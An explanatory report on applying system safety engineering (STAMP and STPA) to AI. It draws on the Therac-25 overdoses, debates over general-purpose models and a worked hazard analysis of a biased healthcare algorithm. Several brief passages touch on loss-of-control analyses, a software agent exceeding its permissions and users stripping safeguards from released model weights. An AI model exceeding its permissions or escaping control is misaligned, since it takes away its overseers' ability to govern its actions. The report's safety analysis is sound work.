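# System safety engineering as a common framework for present AI harms and catastrophic risk

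## What is system safety engineering?

System safety engineering is the discipline of preventing harm by designing and managing a whole system, including the machinery, the people who run it and the organisations responsible for it. Engineers developed it for missiles, aircraft, chemical plants and medical equipment, and some researchers now want to apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). Much of its current vocabulary comes from Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Safety-III*, she defines safety as freedom from losses that a system's stakeholders find unacceptable.

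Safety in this sense differs from reliability. A part is reliable if it consistently meets its specification. A system is safe if it stays out of states that lead to harm, which depends on where and how people use it. Leveson gives the example of a gun that is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded shopping mall, but is safe to fire only in the desert.

For a long time, engineers could ignore the difference between reliability and safety. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, explains that they could test electromechanical machines almost exhaustively and remove the design errors before anyone used them. The remaining failures came from random wear, so reliability was nearly the same as safety. This stopped being true with software, which does not wear out. A program carries out its instructions, and whether those instructions are dangerous depends on what the program is connected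 to.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, began to sell in late 1982. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*.

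The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam about 100 times stronger than the one used for electron treatment at a target, and a cone-shaped filter then evened out and weakened the X-rays. A turntable moved the target and filter into the beam for X-rays, or scanning magnets for electrons. If the turntable was in the wrong position, the strong beam could give the patient an overdose. An earlier model, the Therac-20, guarded against this with mechanical interlocks and independent protective circuits. On the Therac-25, AECL relied mostly on software for this protection.

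On 21 March 1986, an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when the prescription called for "e" for electrons. She corrected the letter, pressed return through the remaining fields and saw the message "beam ready". One routine in the program had already set the beam from her first entry, while another set the turntable from her correction, and no check compared the two settings. The fault appeared only when an operator made an edit during the roughly eight seconds that the program needed to set the magnets.

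The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", along with a dose reading of 6 units out of the 202 the operator had requested. Such pauses were routine, so she pressed the key to proceed, according to Leveson and Turner. She could not see or hear the patient, who was in a shielded room with the video monitor unplugged and the audio monitor broken. Later simulations put his dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, against a prescription of 180, and he died five months after the overdose. Three weeks after his overdose, the same fault fatally overdosed a second patient in Tyler.

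Leveson points out in *Medical Devices* that the Therac-25's software had worked tens of thousands of times before it hurt anyone, and AECL assumed that it was safe because it was reliable. Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, found the best evidence against that assumption. His centre taught students on a Therac-20, and whenever a new class arrived, the machine blew fuses and tripped its breakers. Borger traced the trouble to the students' odd ways of editing their entries, which set off the same software error that had killed the patients in Tyler. The error was only a nuisance on the Therac-20 because the machine's protective circuits kept the beam off.

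The Therac-25 is unusual in that a coding error lay behind the Tyler deaths. Leveson and Turner say that in most computer-related accidents the program meets its requirements, but the requirements left something out. The loss of the Mars Polar Lander is an example of this more common pattern. Sensors in the spacecraft's legs gave a false signal as the legs unfolded, which was expected behaviour, but nobody had written it into the software requirements. The software treated the signal as touchdown and shut off the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in a handbook for practitioners, point out that no component failed.

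### Losses, hazards and constraints

The handbook gives the field's basic terms exact meanings. The examples here apply them to the Therac-25.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | An outcome that stakeholders regard as unacceptable | A patient dies of radiation injury |
| Hazard | A state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are at their worst | The strong beam leaves the machine with nothing in place to spread it |
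| Safety constraint | A condition the system must satisfy to stay out of a hazardous state | The strong beam must never leave the machine unspread |
| Emergent property | A property that arises from how parts interact and that nobody can read off the parts one by one | Safety: one software error was harmless in the Therac-20 and lethal in the Therac-25 |

The clause about the surroundings matters because designers often cannot control them. An unspread beam injures nobody in an empty room, but designers cannot count on the room being empty, just as the designers of a nuclear plant cannot choose the wind. They can, however, prevent the unspread beam or the radioactive release. A hazard is also different from a fault. A broken microswitch is one possible cause of the hazard, and analysts who start with broken parts tend to miss hazards that arise when nothing has broken.

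Some constraints apply after a hazard has occurred. For example, if the beam goes out unspread, the machine must detect it and limit the damage. The Therac-25 could not do this either, because such an intense beam saturated the chambers that measured the dose, and they gave a low reading.

Before the analysis starts, stakeholders decide which losses count. Leveson and Thomas give examples ranging from death and pollution to leaked information and dissatisfied customers, so the first step of any analysis involves a choice of values that engineering cannot settle. Rather than starting from losses, Erik Hollnagel proposes defining safety as a state in which as many things as possible go right. Leveson considers this definition too vague to use, because a chemical plant can meet its daily quota while poisoning the neighbourhood.

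### From missile programmes to STAMP

For centuries engineers handled complexity by taking a system apart, studying each piece and combining the results. According to Leveson and Thomas, this works when the pieces operate independently, they behave the same alone as in the whole, no feedback loops connect them, and an analyst can examine their interactions two at a time. Military systems built after the Second World War fit all of these conditions poorly. Engineers first used systems theory, which studies a whole together with the interactions inside it, in the missile and early-warning systems of the 1950s and 1960s.

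The sociologist Charles Perrow brought the problem to a wider public in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that some accidents are a normal product of systems in which parts interact in ways nobody can foresee and disturbances spread before anyone can step in. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Leveson credits him with the term "system accident", for a loss that arises from interactions between components rather than the failure of one. Perrow was pessimistic about preventing such accidents, but Leveson treats them as errors of system design, which engineers can do something about.

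Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, added an account of how systems become less safe over time. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) examines how people at every level, from legislators through managers to operators, adapt their work to competition and cost. In a passage that Leveson quotes, he describes them as "responding to the standing request to be more productive and less costly". Each adaptation makes sense locally, but together they move the system towards the limits of safe operation. An ordinary variation in someone's behaviour then sets off the accident, and without that trigger, another would probably have set it off.

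Traces of such drift appear in the Therac-25's history. AECL did not duplicate all the older hardware interlocks and relied on the computer to do their job. Operators complained that data entry took too long, so AECL let them confirm values with the return key. At one clinic the machine reported an average of 40 minor dose faults on some days, and people get used to continuing when faults are that frequent.

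Leveson (2004) combined these ideas in the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), which she later explained at length in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). STAMP explains accidents as the result of inadequate control over a system's behaviour. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) states that risk therefore depends on how well the controls enforce the safety constraints, not on the probability and severity of failures.

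### The control loop

The basic unit of STAMP is a feedback loop. A controller, which may be a person or a program, has goals to reach and constraints to enforce. It uses a process model, which represents the state and behaviour of the thing it controls. In a person, this model is a set of beliefs; in software, it is the values of certain variables. The controller issues a command based on the model, and the command changes the controlled process. The controller then uses feedback about the change to update its model before it acts again.

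At Tyler, the operator was a controller, and the accelerator was the process she controlled. The feedback she received was a reading of 6 units, from which she could only conclude that the patient had received too low a dose. Her command to proceed was reasonable given her process model, but that model was false.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022), which applies Leveson's work to AI, lists four things a controller needs: a goal, the power to act on the process, the ability to observe its state, and a model of how it behaves. The operator had only the first two. Calling the event "operator error" would direct attention to the operator, who was the one part of the control loop working as anyone could expect.

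Her keystroke was an unsafe control action, a command that creates a hazard in the conditions under which the controller gives it. A control action can be unsafe in four ways: a necessary command is missing, a command is wrong, it comes too early or too late, or it lasts too long or stops too soon. A loss scenario is the combination of causes that produces an unsafe control action or stops a safe one from taking effect. At Tyler, those causes included the saturated chambers, the cryptic error message and the dead monitors.

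These control loops form a hierarchy. AECL was above the operator, and its commands were design changes, manuals and notices to users. Its feedback was the reports that hospitals sent in. In June 1985 a physicist in Marietta, Georgia, asked the company whether the machine could fire in electron mode without spreading the beam, and its engineers answered that it could not. In February 1986 AECL told a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that no malfunction could have caused a patient's injuries. AECL's staff interpreted each new report using a process model in which overdoses were impossible.

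Regulators were at the level above. Canadian officials asked AECL for additional hardware interlocks in November 1985, four months before the first Tyler overdose, but the request did not take effect in time. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had AECL's accident report by mid-April 1986, after both Tyler overdoses, and declared the machine defective on 2 May. AECL's final plan of corrections, which included an independent hardware shutdown, followed in July 1987.

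The control structure is the whole hierarchy of controllers, with commands running down it and feedback running up. Leveson and Thomas use "control" broadly, to include interlocks and maintenance procedures as well as regulation, insurance, the courts and workplace culture. AI safety researchers often use the word more narrowly, for safeguards in case a model works against its operators.

### How STAMP differs from the older methods

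Most hazard analysis before STAMP, and much of it since, traces chains of failures. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could produce it. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the ways each component might fail and works forwards to the effects. Psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model represents an organisation's defences as slices with holes in them, and an accident occurs when the holes line up.

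These methods serve their intended purposes well. Fault trees expose single points of failure and show which combinations of failures matter most. FMEA makes engineers examine a design part by part, and both methods support useful calculations for hardware that wears out at a known rate. Reason counted management decisions among the slices, which encourages investigators to look beyond the last person who touched the controls. Leveson and Thomas nonetheless class his model with the failure chains. That is a severe reading, but the Therac-25 shows that the model leaves out how the slices affect one another. An operator testified that her instructors had told her of "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible, and her trust in those mechanisms made her less effective as a safeguard.

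AECL had drawn up a fault tree in 1983. The analysts excluded residual software errors and gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹. Leveson and Turner could find no justification for that figure. AECL blamed a July 1985 overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, on a microswitch, modified the machine, and claimed that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. The physicist at Yakima later wrote that, because of this claimed improvement, the staff had not believed a malfunction was possible when their own patient was burned.

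How much the method was to blame is debatable. When AECL repeated the analysis after the accidents, it used an FMEA that included software, which identified functions that needed closer inspection. A consultant then inspected the code and could not vouch for beam scanning or energy selection, so AECL fitted computer-independent interlocks for both. The old tools led to the right repair once they were applied to the whole machine. But Leveson objects to more than careless use of these methods. Methods that start from failures have no starting point in a case like the Mars lander, in which no component failed, and software has no random failure rate to use in the calculations.

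Engineers often reply that they cannot make decisions without predicted probabilities. Leveson's counterexample is SUBSAFE, the submarine safety programme that the US Navy created after losing the *Thresher* in 1963. SUBSAFE accepts only verifiable evidence, such as measurements and test results, and excludes predicted probabilities. Before SUBSAFE the Navy lost a submarine about every three years, and in the following 54 years it lost none that belonged to the programme. Much else about submarines changed over that time, so the record is better evidence that engineers can work without predicted probabilities than that SUBSAFE caused the improvement.

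STAMP is a model of how accidents happen. Leveson describes it as an extension of the older assumptions, and it still includes component failure as one cause among several. To anticipate accidents, analysts use a procedure called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). They examine a design or an existing system to find out how the commands in its control structure could lead to a hazard, so that designers can eliminate or contain it. Leveson and Thomas, who teach the method, report that it has matched or outperformed the older techniques in every comparison.

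Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST) is for accidents that have already happened. An investigator who uses it asks why the control structure did not prevent the loss, rather than looking for a root cause, which Leveson holds does not exist. At Tyler, the investigator would start with a fast typist and soon turn to the company, which, according to the hospital's physicist, told him after the first overdose that it knew of no others.

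## Why do some researchers want one safety framework for present harms and catastrophes?

The two research communities that study AI harms have mostly worked apart. Researchers in fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics (FATE) study harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination. AI safety researchers concentrate on accidents and on the catastrophes that more capable systems could cause. A workshop at Stanford University brought both groups together in November 2023. According to *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024), one speaker, Shazeda Ahmed, described AI safety as a community with its own terminology, its own source texts and close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Another speaker, Shalaleh Rismani, proposed using STPA to identify the risks of machine learning systems.

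Several researchers, including Rismani, have applied system safety engineering to AI, and some of them think it can cover both biased decisions and catastrophic accidents. They argue that AI harms depend on how people use a model, not only on the model itself. In their view, biased decisions, malfunctions and disasters all result from inadequate control over the system that contains the model, so one kind of analysis can cover them all. No single author sets out the argument this way, and some of its steps are stronger than others.

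An early version of the argument for one framework appears in *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021), which addresses researchers in AI safety, fair machine learning and human-in-the-loop autonomy. All three fields turn social situations into mathematical problems, which can leave out something important. The paper urges researchers to anticipate the social risks of their tools as part of building AI systems.

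### Harm arises in use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that safety is not a property of the model itself. They point out that companies pay testers to attack their models before release, researchers try to repair brittle alignment techniques, and policymakers look for an amount of training computation above which a model becomes dangerous. All three groups assume that a model can be safe or unsafe on its own. Narayanan and Kapoor compare trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad purposes.

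Jeffrey Snover, a retired Microsoft and Google engineer, came to a similar view after a STAMP workshop at MIT. In *AI Safety Is a Category Error* (2026), he argues that a hard disk can't be called safe or unsafe until someone says what it is for. A system that keeps a hospital's patient records on a single disk is unsafe, but the same disk may be part of a safe system if it holds one of many copies spread over three data centres. Snover also imagines an application that lets a model answer only "hot dog" or "not hot dog", which stays safe however capable the model is. The same model would be dangerous if it recommended diagnoses in a rural emergency room with no doctor checking them.

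Something similar happens when a company moves a working product to a new place. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), a speaker named Cummings cited Cruise, which expanded its self-driving car service to San Francisco without training the cars enough on articulated buses.

Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, gives cases in which reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. A more accurate facial recognition system can do more harm if the people who run it want to marginalise a group. Weather models often predict wrongly without making flying unsafe, because crews get real-time measurements and train for sudden changes.

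These examples show that safety depends on use, but not that the model matters little. Snover's hot-dog application is safe because its designers let the model do almost nothing, whereas companies sell their most capable models on the range of things they can do. The outcome depends more on the model when the system lets it take more actions.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it, and that choosing between them takes skill. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, complain that attention has shifted from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", which they consider the opposite of what engineers need. Their complaint is about emphasis, so an engineer could share it and still agree with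 Cullen.

### Bias, malfunction and disaster as failures of control

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) defined an accident as a case where a designer had an objective in mind but the system produced harmful and unexpected results. It sorted accidents into five problems by where the technical design process went wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024), a workshop paper that had circulated since 2020, looked for real cases of three of those problems.

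One problem is safe exploration, or how a system can learn by trial without hurting anyone. Raji and Dobbe apply it to car companies that collect data from vehicles on public roads. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck near Williston, Florida, and killed its driver. The car did not recognise the truck, so it neither warned him nor braked. In theory he was protected because he could override the system at any moment, which AI researchers call safe interruptibility. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that he had relied on the automation too much, and that Tesla's way of monitoring his hands on the wheel did not keep him engaged. The design therefore did not ensure that he would use the override.

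Another problem is avoiding negative side effects. Here Raji and Dobbe discuss a class action against Netflix, which had exposed customers' viewing records in a contest to improve its recommendations. Netflix cancelled the contest, but Raji and Dobbe doubt that it would have done so if US law didn't protect video records unusually well. They object to the term "side effect" because companies sometimes know that their choices work against people with less power. They also count harms that occur before anyone uses a model, such as the low pay of workers who label its training data.

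Their third case concerns scalable oversight, the difficulty of checking a system when good feedback is rare or expensive. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a version of IBM's Watson meant to advise on cancer treatment. Privacy law prevented Watson from using patient records, so its advice came from official guidelines and journal articles. The advice was often too general to help, and Watson could not adapt when doctors changed their practice based on very few patients. The centre ended the project before any physician relied on the tool to treat a patient.

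The cases Raji and Dobbe examine show that technical safety problems can look solved on paper while the organisation around the machine leaves them unsolved. Raji and Dobbe also conclude that investigators hardly ever attribute such cases to a technical malfunction, but a handful of cases, picked because they matched entries on a list, cannot support "hardly ever".

In his 2022 chapter, Dobbe organised the same ideas into seven lessons, all taken from Leveson. Most are familiar from the Therac-25: reliability does not make a machine or its software safe, chains of events cannot fully explain an accident, operators err because of the conditions they work in, systems drift towards higher risk, and blame is the enemy of safety. Another lesson is that probabilities may not be the best way to understand and communicate risk. This applies to machine learning because training a model to score well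 on an objective makes bad outputs rarer, but the objective does not state which outputs must never occur, so the safety constraint is missing. Dobbe illustrates the lessons with predictive policing and Dutch childcare benefits as well as the Tesla crash and the Boeing 737 MAX, applying the same ideas to discrimination and fatal accidents.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) makes the widest comparison. One of its cases shows how a biased decision can be a failure of control. A US healthcare algorithm allocated care to high-risk patients, using the cost of their past care to measure how ill they were. Black patients spend far less on care than others with equivalent conditions, so the algorithm systematically underestimated their needs. Its developers missed this even though they had worried about bias.

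In STAMP's terms, the algorithm received feedback about spending, but its process model used it as feedback about illness. The operator at Tyler had a similar problem when she read a dose from saturated sensors.

Kroll and colleagues go through past disasters and draw six "unlearned lessons" about organisations, which they then look for in the AI industry.

| Unlearned lesson | Example from the past | Expression in AI |
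|---|---|---|
| Poor risk perception | Before the Challenger explosion, some people at NASA and its contractors knew the risk, but the organisations did not act on it | Developers treat a good benchmark score as safety |
| Incentives | Under business pressure, Boeing suppressed safety work on a new subsystem of the 737 MAX | Companies reward releases and growth, and safety reviewers cannot veto a launch |
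| Permanent rush cultures | Chernobyl's operators ran a safety test hours late, at night, because nearby factories needed power to meet their quotas | Companies see themselves in a race and ship test versions that others come to depend on |
| No bad news | Silicon Valley Bank's risk staff found that rising interest rates could hurt it, and then changed the assumptions in their model | Companies sideline research on harms or send it through lawyers and publicists |
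| Safe components do not imply safe systems | Investigators of Chernobyl found no specific component failure to explain it | Developers delegate safety to filters and to models that check other models |
| Kick the can | Pilots took the blame for the crash of Air France flight 447, which arose from how they and the autopilot interacted | Providers put a "human in the loop" and disclaim harms that occur later |

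### A shared method or a shared cause?

The second step of the argument is partly a definition, although it sounds like an empirical finding. An analyst who adopts STAMP will describe both a biased algorithm and a reactor fire as failures of control, whatever caused them. This shared description cannot by itself show that the two events have the same origin, and it is useful only if it helps people find something they would otherwise miss.

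System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) can analyse both present harms and catastrophes because it starts from whatever losses the stakeholders name. Dobbe notes that people have used system safety methods to promote fairness, privacy and access as well as physical safety. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) extends the possible losses to economic collapse and human extinction. Adding these losses does not change the procedure. Dobbe warns in his 2022 chapter that these methods impose power relationships of their own, and he wants vulnerable people to take part in designing the controls.

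Even the weak claim holds only under certain conditions. Valenzuela and Harding report from the Stanford workshop that STPA assumes people have some control over the system and already know which losses they care about. It could therefore hide losses that nobody thought to list, and could work poorly for chatbots, whose inputs and outputs are open-ended. Kroll and colleagues leave open whether STAMP's usefulness will carry over to AI at all. They ask whether it needs changes for software that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following written rules, and whether translating social harms into engineering terms strips out what matters about them. They also fear that people will take a completed analysis as proof that a system is safe, and that more detail will make this mistake more tempting.

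A stronger claim is that present harms and catastrophes have the same causes. The six lessons nearly imply this, since they explain very different disasters by rushed work, suppressed warnings and bad incentives. If that is right, a company that fixed those conditions would reduce both kinds of harm.

The evidence for a shared cause is thin. Kroll and colleagues drew their cases from organisations where something went badly wrong, but many organisations that rush and hide bad news never have a disaster. Without comparing the two groups, nobody can tell how much rushing and hiding bad news raise the risk. The immediate causes also differ. A better measure of illness would have largely fixed the healthcare algorithm, but it would not stop a software agent from exceeding its permissions. If there is a shared cause, it lies in the upper levels of the control structure, among managers, owners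 and regulators.

Kroll and colleagues give site reliability engineering, a discipline associated with Google, as one example of software companies repairing those upper levels. Company leaders agree in advance on how much downtime a service may have. When a service exceeds that limit, engineers can delay new features, and an executive who overrules them must explain the decision afterwards. This gives engineers standing to say no, which several of the six lessons call for. However, companies have a financial reason to limit downtime, and they lose little money when an algorithm passes over a patient. Kroll and colleagues accept that regulators must apply pressure where a firm's own interests do not.

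### Disagreement about catastrophe

Supporters of the method disagree about which catastrophes it should address. Kroll and colleagues say their approach should prevent "both everyday misbehavior and large-scale crises", but they reject the idea of risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, along with risk from hypothetical future inventions. They see concern about existential risk as the product of a small, influential community that ignores the lessons of safety science. They want the field to focus on present harms, which fall most heavily on marginalised people. The large-scale harms in Dobbe's 2025 brief are ecological damage, deepening inequality and attacks on democracy by the people who own AI infrastructure.

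Other users of STAMP apply it to the scenario that Kroll and colleagues set aside. Barrett and colleagues analyse how people could lose control of AI systems, though they leave out the problem of alignment and say it is an open question whether their framework suits systems at or above human-level ability. A 2026 forum essay on *Engineering a Safer World* treats human extinction as the visible outcome of failures that build up over a long time in ordinary processes. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes STPA as a method that analysts have only just begun to apply to the most advanced AI.

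Kroll and colleagues make a sound methodological point: risk arises as components interact in a particular system, and to examine that system's control structure, an analyst must know who controls what and what feedback they get. STPA could not be applied to a speculative superintelligence with no developer, operators or connections to anything else.

But this is a reason to specify the scenario rather than exclude it. Engineers use hazard analysis on designs precisely because the system has not been built yet. The first of the six lessons also counts against excluding the scenario, because Kroll and colleagues list limited imagination about what could go wrong among the causes of poor risk perception. When AECL's analysts left software errors out of their fault tree for the Therac-25, no patient had yet received an overdose, so that danger was hypothetical too. STPA does not require a probability,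 so an analyst who doubts that extinction is likely can still include it among the losses.

### Can general-purpose AI be safe?

The sharpest dispute concerns general-purpose AI, meaning models that their makers offer for almost any task. In January 2025, 96 experts published the *International AI Safety Report*, which reviewed the risks of these models and the available technical remedies. Dobbe wrote his brief in reply a week later. The experts had defined the safety of an AI system as the avoidance of harmful outputs, and they found that no current method reliably prevents even overtly unsafe ones. This did not surprise Dobbe, who argued that the methods they reviewed make a model's outputs more reliable, but that safety is a property of the larger system and cannot be achieved by improving outputs alone. He welcomed their remark that the field needs system safety approaches, but regretted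 that the executive summary omitted it.

Dobbe's main argument against general-purpose models uses what Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. The strength of steel limits what a bridge designer can attempt, but software has no such limit, so its designers keep adding functions until they reach the limit of what they can understand. When problems appear, competition pushes companies to patch the software rather than rethink its design. Leveson considers flawed requirements, like those behind the loss of the Mars lander, most dangerous when nobody understands what the software should or should not do.

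Dobbe argues that large generative models have this problem to an extreme degree. Even their developers cannot explain how they work internally. Companies also train them before most of their uses exist and far from the doctors or benefits officers who know what a safe answer would be in their setting, so nobody can write complete requirements. He concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron.

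The slogan combines two claims. The first is that nobody can call a general-purpose model safe in isolation. This follows from defining safety as a property of systems, and it is equally true of a hard disk. The second is that systems built on such models are more dangerous because the models are complex and inscrutable. This is an empirical claim that could be true of some systems and false of others.

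Dobbe's example of weather forecasting shows why the second claim does not follow from the first. A system with an unreliable component can be safe if people have designed the system to catch the errors. Someone could put a general-purpose model inside a narrow application, restrict what the model can do, and analyse the application like any other. Dobbe is more measured in the text than in the heading, answering "In some ways, yes" to the question of whether general-purpose systems are fundamentally unsafe. For many safety-critical settings, he recommends simpler models that engineers can understand.

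People who work on the models themselves can reply that anyone designing controls around a model needs to know what it can do and how it is likely to behave. Supporters of the system view make part of this argument too. Snover's first instruction to engineers is to understand the flaws of their components. AI models, unlike disks, don't come with measured failure rates, and he calls turning vague worries about models into measurements the most important unsolved problem in the area. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* contains a safety constraint requiring safeguards to match or exceed "the actual capabilities and autonomy level" of the deployed model at all times. Nobody can enforce that constraint without testing the model, and a test that underestimates the model would leave the controllers with a false process model.

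Kroll and colleagues accept part of this. They call good scores on robustness or bias tests necessary for responsible design, and deny only that such scores establish safety. The remaining disagreement is about where money and attention should go, and no study in this literature compares what an extra hour of model testing achieves with what an extra hour of system design achieves.

One objection is that a general-purpose model has no fixed use to analyse. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from a system with a purpose and a list of losses, but a company that releases a chatbot to the public cannot list everything its customers will try. If it also publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, anyone can run a copy without the company's filters or monitoring. That copy keeps only the safeguards trained into the model, and users may be able to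 remove those too.

Advocates of system safety can answer that the company itself is a system with a fixed purpose. It trains models, tests them, decides whether to release them and monitors what happens afterwards. People issue commands and receive feedback at each stage, so an analyst can draw the control structure without knowing how the product will be used. That analysis can show whether a failed test would stop a release, but not whether the test measured the right thing. A hospital or a benefits office can follow Dobbe's advice to choose a simpler model, but a company whose product is the general-purpose model would have to sell something else.

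## How is the hazard analysis of an AI system carried out?

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) has four steps. Analysts decide which losses to prevent, draw the control structure, look for commands that could create a hazard, and work out what could cause each of those commands. Leveson and Thomas teach the steps using an aircraft's brakes. A US healthcare algorithm used the cost of patients' care to measure how ill they were. It is a good example for AI because researchers could see its inputs, its scores and what happened to the patients.

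*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) exposed the bias by comparing the algorithm's scores with patients' health records. The paper did not use STPA, so the hazard analysis below is this report's own illustration, based on the facts in the paper.

The algorithm selected patients for a care management programme, which gives people with complex health needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. It used patients' insurance claims from one year to predict their medical costs in the next. Its inputs included diagnoses, medicines and costs from the claims, but not race. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme. For patients with scores above the 55th percentile, doctors received information about them and a prompt to consider enrolment. The study covered 6,079 Black patients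 and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

### Choosing the losses

Leveson and Thomas suggest that analysts list the stakeholders, ask what each of them values, and turn each value into a loss. Patients value their lives and fair treatment, so this analysis starts from two losses:

- **Loss of life:** a patient dies of an illness that the programme could have helped to manage.
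- **Loss of equal access:** Black patients get fewer places than equally sick White patients.

The study found that Black patients had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score. Earlier trials and long-term studies suggest that differences of this size correspond to differences in mortality of 7.6% and 30% respectively. These figures indicate how much sicker the Black patients were. The study documents unequal access, but it did not count how many people died because they did not get a place.

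A hospital might add loss of money to the list. Obermeyer and colleagues consider it reasonable to predict costs, since the programme exists partly to reduce them. An analyst who ignored money would struggle to understand why the maker designed the algorithm as it did.

Next, the analyst draws a boundary around the parts of the system that its designers can control. The hospital cannot give every patient a car or a job with time off for appointments, but the hospital and the algorithm's maker can change how patients get into the programme. The boundary therefore includes the maker, the algorithm, the hospital's managers and its doctors.

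Two hazards can arise inside this boundary. The programme might leave out patients who are sicker than those it enrols, or it might give equally sick patients different chances of a place depending on their race. "The algorithm is biased" would not count as a hazard under the handbook's rules, because it names one component as the cause before the analysis has begun. Leveson and Thomas also advise against using "unsafe" in the description of a hazard, since the description should specify what unsafe means.

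The analyst derives the safety constraints by restating each hazard as a requirement that rules it out. The programme must enrol sicker patients ahead of healthier ones, and equally sick patients must have the same chance of a place regardless of race.

### Drawing the control structure

For each controller, the analyst identifies its responsibilities, the information it needs to carry them out, and the feedback that would provide that information. Analysts usually draw the result as a diagram, but a table can hold the same information for a system this small.

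| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm's maker | Chooses what the algorithm learns to predict | How accurately the algorithm predicts costs |
| Hospital managers | Set the score thresholds | The study does not describe any |
| The algorithm | Puts patients forward automatically or refers them to their doctors | Insurance claims and, during training, the following year's costs |
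| Doctors | Enrol the patients referred to them, or decline to | Health records, claims and the patients themselves |

Leveson and Thomas say that drawing the control structure sometimes makes flaws "painfully obvious", such as a controller that lacks the feedback it needs. Here, the doctors know most about how sick the patients are, but the algorithm determines which patients they get prompts about. The analyst would also ask the managers how they know whether the programme is reaching the right people.

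### Testing each command

The analyst then considers the four ways each command could be unsafe. The table below shows these for the algorithm's command to put a patient forward automatically.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Resulting hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The algorithm does not put forward a patient who has several chronic illnesses but received little treatment last year | The programme leaves out a sicker patient; chances differ by race |
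| Wrongly given | The algorithm puts forward a patient with high costs while sicker patients have no place | The programme leaves out a sicker patient; chances differ by race |
| Mistimed | The algorithm puts forward a patient with worsening diabetes only after an emergency has raised the patient's costs | The programme leaves out a sicker patient until the emergency |
| Wrong duration | The algorithm stops putting forward an enrolled patient whose costs have fallen but who is still ill | The programme drops a sicker patient |

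The study does not describe how patients leave the programme, so the last row is a question for the hospital. If a patient can be removed for a low score, then one whose costs fell because the programme worked could lose the help that was keeping their costs down.

Each entry lists the controller, the command, how the command goes wrong, the circumstances and the hazard. The circumstances must be the real ones, so the first row refers to a patient with several chronic illnesses, not one whom the algorithm rates as healthy. A mistaken rating is a possible cause of the unsafe command, and the analyst looks for causes in the next step.

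Leveson and Thomas would keep the first row even though a doctor can still enrol a patient whom the algorithm missed. STPA assumes the worst case, in which that safeguard does not work.

They also claim that their four types provably cover every way a command can be unsafe. The analysis can still be incomplete, because analysts have to think of the commands and the circumstances themselves. For example, an analyst who looked only at the algorithm's commands would miss the maker's decision to have it predict costs. That decision is unsafe when the hospital wants to find the sickest patients and some groups receive less care than others for the same illness.

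### Tracing the causes

The algorithm might pass over a very sick patient for any of the four general reasons Leveson and Thomas give for an unsafe command: the controller breaks down, its decision rule is flawed, another controller gives it a bad command, or its process model is wrong. A process model can be wrong because feedback is false, late or missing, or because the controller misinterprets it.

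No part of the system had failed in this case. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups: at the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. It also had their diagnoses, but it had learned to weight all its inputs by how well they predicted the following year's costs. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including the barriers poor patients face in getting care, Black patients' lower trust in the health system, and discrimination.

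Both losses come from using costs as feedback about illness. A sick patient whose costs are low gets a low score and no place in the programme, the illness goes unmanaged, and in the worst case the patient dies. Black patients are more likely to get a score that is too low, so they have less access to the programme. At the 97th percentile, the threshold for an automatic place, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8.

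The maker's own checks could easily miss the problem, because the industry also judged such algorithms by how accurately they predicted costs. The Society of Actuaries used this measure when it evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one. An algorithm could do well on that test because it had learned the pattern that made it unfair.

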